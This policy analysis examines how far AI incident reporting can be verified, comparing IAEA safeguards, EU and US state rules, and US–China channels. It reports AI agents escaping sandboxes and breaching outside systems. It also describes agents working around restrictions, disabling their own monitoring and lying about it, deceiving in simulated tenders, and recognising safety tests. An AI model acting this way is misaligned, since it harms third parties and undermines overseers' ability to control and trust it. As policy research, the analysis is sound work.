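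Iran let inspectors return to some facilities, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the undamaged ones, the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board. Iran ended the inspection arrangement on 20 November, the day the board passed a new resolution on Iran's nuclear programme. American and Israeli forces attacked again in February 2026, and the IAEA stopped its remaining checks. Inspectors have since returned to the Bushehr power plant, but it was the only site they inspected in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026).

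Satellite images help a little, but they can show vehicles without showing what is inside them. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. Iran declared an enrichment plant in June 2025, but the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is also in the tunnels. The declaration would count as an entry in a record, but it gives inspectors very little information.

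Iran, which is refusing the IAEA access, told the agency in November 2026 that talks on monitoring can't proceed while the US president threatens further attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is*, 2026). Iran also worries that others will misuse information from inspections. Four Western governments reply that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to returning and has long been ready to return.

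A country that was hiding uranium would refuse inspections, but so might one that feared inspectors' findings would help its enemies choose targets. Refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that a country is hiding uranium. Iran's earlier failure to explain undeclared material is a better reason for suspicion. The IAEA has concluded only that it can't verify what happened to the uranium, not that Iran diverted it.

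In September 2026 the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China, which opposed the board's decision, can veto any action. Inspectors can establish that information is missing, but they depend on governments to act on that finding.

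AI records could be even harder to recover after a gap. Inspectors can weigh Iran's uranium again if it turns up, but a developer that stops logging its agents for six months may leave them nothing to measure, even if it later lets them in.

### Would nuclear methods work for AI?

The most basic obstacle is that incidents have no material balance. Uranium doesn't appear or disappear in storage, so if a state leaves some out of its accounts, the totals may not add up. No similar rule determines how many incidents a company should have had, so leaving one out of its report creates no discrepancy.

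Software is also easy to copy, and a thief who copies a model leaves the original intact, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the owner 8 kg short. The copy can then run in another country, where the first country's inspectors have no right to visit the operator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists further difficulties that researchers have raised, including AI's rapid change, its opacity and the large number of people who develop it. It also cites Sastry and colleagues, who note that chips, unlike uranium, give off no radiation to help inspectors find them.

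Private companies run most of the powerful AI models, and many more companies use them. Private companies run nuclear plants too, but governments license the plants and require operators to account for their nuclear material. Few governments know which companies on their territory run AI agents, let alone for how many hours. Companies may also fear that inspectors will leak their models or data.

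People who think AI agreements can be verified mostly propose tracking computing hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that a trained model is intangible, but points out that developing a frontier model takes very expensive equipment and a lot of energy. It also rejects the claim that the IAEA has failed, arguing that most assessments find the agency remarkably successful at monitoring for non-compliance.

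Baker and colleagues give the most detailed version of this case, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Their two main goals closely match correctness and completeness. Inspectors would check that a state's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that it has no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres.

They propose six largely independent ways to do this:

- Security features built into AI chips could record what the chips do.
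- Devices attached to the cables between chips could intercept the data that passes through them.
- Sensors could measure a data centre's power use and other physical signs of activity.
- Employees could report violations through protected whistleblower programmes.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Governments could use their intelligence agencies.

The sensors offer the closest equivalent to a nuclear material balance. Inspectors would estimate how much computing a data centre did and compare it with the amount needed for the work the operator declared. If the declared work needs only 70% of the computing, the operator has to explain the other 30%. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether it produces the recorded results. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to exact repetition, including deliberate randomness and rounding errors, and think fairly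 simple methods can remove each of them.

This method could expose some false incident logs. If a developer edited a log to replace an agent's harmful action with a harmless one, inspectors who reran the model on the same inputs would probably get output that didn't match the log. But the method would not show whether a recorded action was an incident, because an agent uses about as much computing to fill in a real government form as to fill in a mock-up.

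Much of the technology does not exist yet or is untested. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but they expect determined governments could get around the chip and sensor methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

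Checking that declarations are complete looks harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, reviewed eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden data centres is the task most likely to fail as violations require less computing. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power use | How visible it is if nobody tries to hide it |
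|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Satellites can usually recognise the large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | The cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | It fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive exterior |

One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its satellite images and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think that if a state actively hides its facilities, even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out.

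Koopmanschap and Barten also attempt a rough balance for chips. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, leaving 4.5 million, or 22%, untraced. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI had located data centres containing only 15% of the total.

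However, they are more optimistic about future chips. A handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so an agreement could track each new chip from the factory. Hidden data centres would then have to use older chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) likewise expects that inspectors would know about large computing clusters, but that violators might run small secret ones and use them to develop better algorithms.

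These proposals also address a different problem. Baker and colleagues limit their work to activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months, such as training a frontier model. An incident can involve one agent on one server for an afternoon. Inspectors who could account for every large data centre in a country would still miss incidents in small ones and those caused by people using a copied model abroad.

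A more realistic first step would be to test correctness at the few companies that run the most capable models. These companies operate from known data centres and already keep logs, so inspectors could sample those logs without finding every chip in the country. The inspectors' conclusion would have to name the companies and systems they checked, just as the IAEA's finding for nuclear-armed states covers only selected facilities.

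Even that may take longer than AI developers need to change their systems completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps. The IAEA began work in 1957 but didn't have the Additional Protocol until 1997, after two states had shown what its inspections could miss.

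## What AI incident reporting rules require in 2026

The AI incident rules in force in December 2026 require a company that discovers a serious enough incident to tell a regulator. Unlike under nuclear safeguards, no inspector routinely checks whether the company left anything out. For the most capable models, only the European Union and California have such rules so far, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect at the beginning of 2027. Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test environment. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia have signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

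Governments have also started to arrange ways of telling each other about incidents. These arrangements are voluntary, unfinished or both.

| Arrangement | Who reports to whom | What triggers a report | Deadline | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay" | No duty to publish |
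| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from 2027 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | New York plans annual reports |
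| OECD reporting framework | Whoever chooses to adopt it | Harm, or an event that could plausibly lead to harm | None | Up to the adopter |
| OECD monitor | Nobody, since software collects news stories | Press coverage | None | Yes |
| Paris Declaration | Governments and companies, to each other | Serious cyber and AI control incidents, and warning signs of serious harm | None | Not specified |
| US–China channel | Each government, to the other | A "serious" incident, with no public definition | "Swiftly", with no public time limit | Apparently not |
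| Singapore's proposed pilot | Participating governments, to each other | Agreed categories, including near misses | Not yet agreed | Secure exchange, so probably not |

None of these arrangements is known to require nil reports or exposure data such as agent-hours. Developers have to report only when an incident occurs, so a developer that had no incidents files nothing, as does one that missed an incident, hid it or decided that it fell below the threshold. Biological weapons declarations, by contrast, are due every year whether or not anything has happened, so other governments can at least see who sent one.

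### Where the rules draw the line

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts, and three of them require harm. The first covers death or injury after somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The second covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The third covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term the law uses only for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth applies, even if nobody is harmed, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside tests designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

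The EU's definition is broader in some ways. It includes serious harm to property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights, as well as death and serious harm to health. The EU also covers more models. It presumes that a model belongs in its top category if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, while California's law starts at 10²⁶. If a model between those two thresholds caused a death, its developer would have to report it under the EU's rules but not under California's.

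"Without undue delay" leaves the deadline open to argument. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for developers to report incidents: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The developer then sends updates and a final report. This seems a sensible way to balance speed and completeness. When OpenAI apologised for its slow disclosure of a breach in Australia, it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

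All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a 72-hour rule doesn't make developers search harder for incidents. Analysts should also consider whether the deadline has passed before drawing conclusions from a lack of reports. Ten days after a suspected incident, a developer in California may have reported nothing and still be within the law.

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, published a framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, such as the kind of harm and the AI system's task. Seven of the criteria are mandatory. If governments adopted the framework, their records would be much easier to compare because they would describe incidents in the same terms. But the framework describes one incident at a time, so a country without incidents would have nothing to fill in. The OECD's incident monitor relies on press reports instead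 of governments, so it misses incidents the press doesn't cover.

Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not sign. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

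The signatories said they were committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the details are much weaker. They "recognize the value" of using the same incident categories, sharing timely information, and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. A signatory that shared nothing for a year could easily argue that it had kept its word. The signatories made a firmer promise on evaluations, agreeing to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Outsiders could eventually learn more from those findings about models' capabilities than about actual incidents.

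### One breach, several records

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and breached Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate. GovAI notes that such voluntary investigations have produced concrete lessons, but their limited scope left important questions unanswered. The breach is a good test of the rules because hardly anyone disputes that it happened.

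California officials put the breach below the state's reporting threshold, which is unsurprising since it didn't injure anyone. The deception clause would apply only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, so breaking into another company's computers is not enough.

The European AI Office found OpenAI's notification insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Fischer and Presta cite. They add that the Office opened an investigation. But on 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission was still planning to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

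It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the breach. The agents caused no death or injury, and arguably no serious harm to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or violation of fundamental rights. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think a research exemption means the law doesn't apply to this kind of testing.

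One argument for a duty to report is that a narrow reading would defeat the purpose of the rule, since regulators want to hear about an agent that escapes and attacks another company before one attacks a hospital. But legislators wrote a list of harms, and a company should arguably be able to tell from that list what it must report. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court may have to decide between them. Until then, the European record will depend partly on how cautious each company's lawyers are, so two developers could have identical breaches and only one might notify the AI Office.

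| Record | What it would show about the breach |
|---|---|
| California's critical safety incidents | Nothing, unless OpenAI reported it voluntarily |
| EU AI Office | A notification, reportedly incomplete |
| New York and Illinois | Nothing, since their laws were not yet in force |
| OECD monitor | Probably an entry, because the press covered the breach |
| US–China channel | Unknown |

The same breach in 2027 would probably leave no trace in New York or Illinois either, because their definitions are so close to California's.

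Someone who compared countries using only mandatory reports could count this breach against Europe and not the United States, even though OpenAI, which developed the agents, and Hugging Face, their victim, are both American companies. Europe would look more dangerous because it has a broader definition of a reportable incident and a regulator that OpenAI chose to notify.

From 2027, a developer might have to report a serious enough incident to the EU, California, New York and Illinois, so adding up their totals could count it four times. California's annual summary will combine reports and remove names, so outsiders may be unable to match its entries to those in other records. Without those matches, they can't use capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of incidents from the overlap between records.

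### The US–China channel after Shenzhen

The US–China incident channel could matter more than any of the laws, because most of the leading AI developers are in those two countries. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced the channel and another exchange, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) described as an AI-specific dialogue scheduled for November.

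The official Chinese and American announcements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American text to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence". The two sides probably mean the same thing, but neither text defines an incident. China expected the next exchange "in November" and the White House "by November". Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) suggested that this exchange would be the two presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen.

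In early October, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed the agenda for the November China-US AI talks (玉渊谭天, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). It wrote that the two sides first had to agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control. They then had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. No other arrangement between governments publicly specifies the consequences of failing to report either.

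On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had still not announced a separate date for the talks or said who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what should happen after an alert.

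Donald Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reported that they agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. Bessent described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). That agreement covers how AI is used and doesn't specify when either government should send an alert.

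The presidents discussed AI in November, but there is no public evidence of a separate session of the AI dialogue or of an alert threshold. They may have agreed on a threshold privately. They expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

A missing threshold also creates a security risk. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria and an understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Suppose an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese company's systems during a test. If Washington considers the event too minor to mention and Beijing considers it serious, Beijing could interpret Washington's silence as a sign of guilt.

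Sending regular messages even when nothing has happened would be an easy improvement. Operators of the hotline between Washington and Moscow have long exchanged test messages every hour, so each side knows that the line works. A monthly message on the AI channel reading "no incidents above the threshold" would be a nil report. It could be false, but it would at least show that someone was on duty.

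### What an empty year would mean

California's first annual summary could well contain no incidents. Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition that the three US states share, although by then agents had broken into several companies. A summary with no incidents for 2026 would be some evidence that no developer had discovered its model killing or injuring anyone, but almost no evidence of how often agents escape.

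An invented example illustrates the threshold's effect. An analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has just had a bad year, with an average of ten breakouts, and a 70% chance that it had a good year, with an average of one. Breakouts are independent of each other. The record then shows no incidents.

| Chance that a breakout leads to a report | Chance of a zero in a bad year | Chance of a zero in a good year | Probability of a bad year, given the zero |
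|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 28% |
| 10% | 37% | 90% | 15% |
| 40% | 2% | 67% | 1% |

The first row is closest to a rule that requires a report only when someone is killed or injured. Zero reports barely change the analyst's opinion in that case, since even a bad year would usually produce none. If the rule also covered near misses and developers reported 40% of breakouts, zero reports would be strong evidence that the year was not a bad one.

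Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect, three states could each record zero incidents for the same year. Together, those records would be only one piece of evidence, because the same few companies would be applying almost the same definition to the same events.

A year without incident notifications would be harder for outsiders to interpret in Europe, and they might not even learn of it, because the AI Office doesn't have to publish what it receives. The Office itself would know, and could compare the lack of notifications with press reports, complaints from victims and notifications in other countries, then ask developers about any mismatch.

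Third countries can't see whether the United States or China has used the channel between them, so they could infer nothing from an apparent lack of reports. Where reporters are few or face censorship, a year with no incidents listed in the OECD monitor would be only weak evidence that none had occurred. The Paris Declaration doesn't create an incident register, so there is no record to check.

Singapore's pilot is still only a proposal, so its designers could make its reports of zero incidents more useful than those from any other scheme. They could ask every participant for a quarterly statement that includes how many hours its agents worked and what share of that work someone monitored. Adding these questions would be much harder after governments had grown used to a form without them.

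### GovAI's proposals and the case against them

In a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara, the research organisation GovAI recommended seven changes to the EU and US state rules. Two of these would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would probably have brought the Hugging Face breach within California's rule. They would also move a record from the first row of the table towards the third.

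Three more of the proposals deal with incidents that might otherwise go unreported. Better ways to trace an agent to its developer would help victims recognise an AI attack. Rules on which data developers must keep would preserve evidence for investigators. GovAI also suggests piloting safe harbours, which would remove one reason to stay silent by limiting the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly. The last two proposals are to have sufficiently serious incidents and near misses investigated independently, and to require developers to plan fixes, with follow-up to make sure that they carry them out and that the whole industry learns the lessons.

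The obvious objection to requiring near-miss reports is the burden on regulators. Suppose a developer runs ten million agent sessions a month and its monitors stop an agent from doing something forbidden in one session out of 10,000. If each counts as a near miss, the regulator receives 1,000 reports a month from one company and may overlook the one that matters. Drug regulators have a similar problem when reports of minor reactions grow much faster than reports of serious ones.

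This is a good argument against requiring a separate report for every near miss, but not against counting them. A developer could send a full report whenever an agent reached somebody else's system, and a monthly total of the attempts its monitors blocked. If it also gave the number of sessions, the regulator could calculate a rate. Most of the work would fall on a few very large companies that already log what their agents do. It would be harder for a university laboratory or a small start-up, but these laws mostly don't cover them.

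Liability is a harder problem, because a company whose systems were damaged by an agent could use the developer's candid report as its main evidence in a lawsuit. Developers currently face little criminal risk in the United States. As Fischer and Presta explain, the main computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, and it is unclear who intended anything when an agent acts by itself. But developers could still lose customers or face civil claims, and wider reporting duties would create more documents that lawyers could obtain.

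A safe harbour that protected a company from all claims over the incidents it reported would leave victims to bear the losses and give the company less reason to prevent incidents. The US aviation reporting system that NASA runs offers narrower protection. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A rule for AI could be similarly limited, stopping plaintiffs from using the report itself but letting them prove the same facts with other evidence. GovAI's suggestion of a trial seems right, because nobody yet knows how much protection it would take to change what AI companies disclose.

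The security objection is strongest for detailed reports. A good account of how an agent escaped could also help someone get another agent out, and an office that collects such accounts from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies. Sharing lessons across the industry increases the number of people who could leak them, and sharing them between the United States and China is even harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that.

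A regulator could promptly publish that one company had three incidents, while withholding the technical details until developers had fixed the weakness. Agent-hours may be commercially sensitive, but a range such as "between 10 million and 50 million" would reveal little to a competitor. That range would leave a fivefold uncertainty in the incident rate, which is large but far better than being unable to estimate a rate at all.

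None of GovAI's seven proposals would require developers to report having had no incidents or to publish their exposure. GovAI wants companies to investigate failures and learn from them, and for that purpose a thorough report on one incident matters more than a record of a year without any. Comparing countries requires a yearly statement from every covered developer giving its number of incidents, even if it is zero, its agent-hours, and the share of those hours that it monitored. Preparing this statement would take much less work than investigating near misses.

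A company could easily falsify a statement that it had zero incidents, so regulators would need some way to test it. They could sample logs or listen to employees. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration promised employees secure and confidential channels. An engineer who knows that the statement is false is often the only person outside management who can correct it.

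## AI incidents disclosed in the United States and silence from China

In 2026, American AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' computers or did things on real websites that nobody had asked them to do. Reuters looked for similar cases involving Chinese models and found no evidence that an agent had escaped to the wider internet by itself. A count of public reports would therefore make China look much safer than the United States, but the difference could also come from how much each country's developers notice and publish.

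### How the American incidents came to light

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI therefore seems to have discovered the breach around August, about two months after it happened, so a stricter reporting deadline could have shortened the roughly three-month delay by only about a month. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

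Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

Anthropic published its own cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, and had usually worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The cases included the unfinished visa applications and a false tip about unsolved murders, which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to a Philadelphia police site in July. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable",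 according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

OpenAI has published the longest list of incidents. By 16 October it had described 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of those agents then falsely denied doing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

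| Incident | Who disclosed it | Approximate time from incident to disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the Medicare portal | OpenAI, to the Australian government | Three months, one of them after discovery |
| Gemini's attacks on three companies | Google, after a newspaper asked | Nearly two months |
| Claude's visa applications | Anthropic | Two to five months |
| Claude's false tip to the police | Anthropic | Two months |
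| Most of OpenAI's 19 cases | OpenAI | Up to five months |

Some of these rows may overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. The delays mean a lack of Chinese reports about the autumn of 2026 is very weak evidence, because American incidents from the same months may not be public yet either.

Comparing American companies by their published incidents is no more reliable than comparing countries that way. Google would look far better than OpenAI, but Google disclosed its case only after a reporter had heard about it. Without that reporter, the attacks on three companies might still not be public.

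Many of these incidents happened while a model was being tested or used inside the company that made it. The Gemini attacks and the Hugging Face breach both happened during tests. The rate of such incidents should probably be measured against the number of hours that developers and testers let agents work with internet access, but no developer in either country is known to publish that number.

### What has come out of China

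Reuters examined more than 200 documents, including university papers and technical reports, and interviewed a dozen experts and people familiar with China's AI industry. It found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested their limits (*China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, AsiaOne, 2026). Not all of these agents came from Chinese developers, and most of the cases were controlled experiments, many designed to provoke failures.

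In a March 2026 experiment, researchers at Beihang University, Peking University and other institutions had agents bid for contracts in a simulated tender. *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals* (Stan, 2026) reports that bidders running on Moonshot's Kimi-K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview lied at least once in 88% of rounds, and those running on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in 84%. When the agents could learn from earlier rounds, their lying rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models gave similar results. A second study found that agents running on both countries' models faked results, and some made up files to hide that a task had failed.

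In these experiments, Chinese models lied about as much as American ones under the same conditions, which makes it harder to attribute China's silence to better-behaved models. The experiments don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

Reuters' failure to find an escape is much less informative. Reuters reviewed mostly published papers and reports, and a company that wanted to hide an escape wouldn't describe it there. If the search had a one in ten chance of finding a hidden escape, an analyst who had put the chance of such an escape at 30% should lower it only to about 28%. Scott Singer, who helps lead research on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had incidents like the Hugging Face breach, because they might not be publicly reported.

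Chinese companies haven't been completely silent. DeepSeek said in September that agents in its training system had tried to fake user requests. Z.ai disabled features of its coding tool after the tool sent users' code to overseas servers without consent. An agent called ROME, which Stan describes as linked to Alibaba, reached an outside machine and mined cryptocurrency until security systems stopped it.

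A small count of incidents can depend heavily on definitions, as ROME shows. ROME reached an outside machine, but Reuters found no evidence that an agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. An analyst with a looser definition of escape could record one Chinese case where Reuters recorded none.

The closest parallel to the American disclosures came in December. According to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), the start-up MiniMax said its new M4 model had shown in testing and training that it could chain together software flaws to escape a sandbox, take control of an external host and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences as a result. It is unclear from this description whether M4 attacked the company unprompted or because testers asked it to try, and only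 an unprompted attack would clearly be an incident.

Chinese developers also publish little about their safety tests. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Only 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result that could be matched to the specific model, and nine of those had it by launch (China Economic Review, *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, 2026). Another 813 had no safety disclosure, and the remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for the specific model.

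The 3.6% figure should be read with caution because the nine companies made 857 releases, an average of 95 each, and many were probably minor versions that few developers anywhere would test separately. The same count for American companies would show how unusual the figure is. Companies may also have tested models without publishing the results. Still, a company that doesn't publish ordinary test results seems unlikely to volunteer an embarrassing incident, so we can infer very little from its silence about incidents.

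### Four explanations and what would separate them

At least four things could explain why so few reports of AI incidents have come out of China. Each would leave outsiders with the same near-empty list, but other evidence would differ.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer capable agents in use | Incidents appear as Chinese models improve and spread | Complete logs that contain few incidents, and low agent-hours |
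| Weaker detection | Developers don't know about their own incidents | Planted test incidents that monitors miss, or victims who find attacks first |
| Private reporting | Chinese regulators know more than the public does | Official totals, or new rules that address failures nobody has announced |
| Concealment | Companies or officials know about incidents and hide them from people who are entitled to know | Employees' accounts, altered logs, or a denial that a victim's records contradict |

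### Fewer capable agents

Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, told reporters in September that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered such cases, and that they "may need to speed up their pace" to feel the risks (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). Huawei sells AI chips and would profit from faster development, but Xu's point about capability could still be right.

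China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, seems to agree that Chinese models lag behind American ones. Its officials told a foreign diplomat in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3, one of the country's most advanced models, was three to six months behind the leading American models. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

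Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June 2026. If Chinese developers are three to nine months behind, similar incidents should begin in China between August 2026 and March 2027. If they also take two to five months to disclose them, as American companies often did, the first reports should appear between October 2026 and August 2027. MiniMax's announcement in December would fit that timetable. Continued silence through late 2027 would count against Xu's explanation, unless the gap had grown.

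But agents behind the frontier can cause incidents too. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false murder tip, is a small model that Anthropic had released nine months earlier. Chinese developers probably had models of similar ability by then. A lag might explain the absence of sophisticated break-ins, but not of clumsy mistakes on real websites.

Chinese models also get plenty of use. In late July 2026 the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, were all Chinese. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 led with 9.77 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, followed by DeepSeek's V4 Flash with 7.3 trillion and Tencent's Hy3 with 4.9 trillion, according to *Big AI keeps making the same mistake about Chinese AI companies* (2026). These counts are a poor measure of national exposure because OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, its customers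 are in many countries, and a token count doesn't distinguish an agent at work from a chatbot answering questions. The counts also exclude the internal tests in which several of the American incidents happened.

The use of Chinese models abroad could still help to separate the explanations, because Chinese regulators and companies can't easily suppress an incident on a German company's server. If agents using Chinese models regularly broke out abroad, foreign users should notice at least some of the cases. Researchers could compare incidents per hour of work between similar foreign customers of Chinese and American models. Equal rates would be evidence against the capability explanation and would make China's domestic silence look more like a reporting problem. Much lower rates for Chinese models would support Xu.

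That comparison would work best for models already on sale. An unreleased model in a Shenzhen laboratory has no foreign customers to observe it.

### Incidents that nobody notices

OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare breach, and a Chinese company with a smaller monitoring team might take longer to discover a similar breach, or never discover it.

Official priorities may have contributed to China's silence. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low governance priority, because the think tank thought the danger unlikely in the near term. A company that follows this ranking would spend its safety budget on other risks. But official concern seems to have grown. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator,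 said that models' escapes from test environments showed "extreme loss-of-control risks". Wang didn't specify whether the companies involved were American or Chinese. That month China also released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. Thorbecke notes that it raises the question of whether AI's development could exceed human control.

Safety tests are becoming less reliable as a substitute for monitoring. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models almost never recognised tests a few months earlier, but now do so nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real work, so testers could underestimate the danger. But this can't explain why China reports fewer incidents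 than the United States, because American models recognise tests at least as often.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy on their own computers, and the developer gets no logs from it. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so even with excellent monitoring, they would miss many incidents involving their models. Whoever runs the copy, possibly in another country, would have to notice the incident and report it.

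There is some evidence that some companies in China catch some problems. Security systems stopped ROME, and MiniMax noticed what M4 could do. But the public list contains only problems that somebody caught, so measuring the detection rate would require planting test incidents.

### Reports that stay within China

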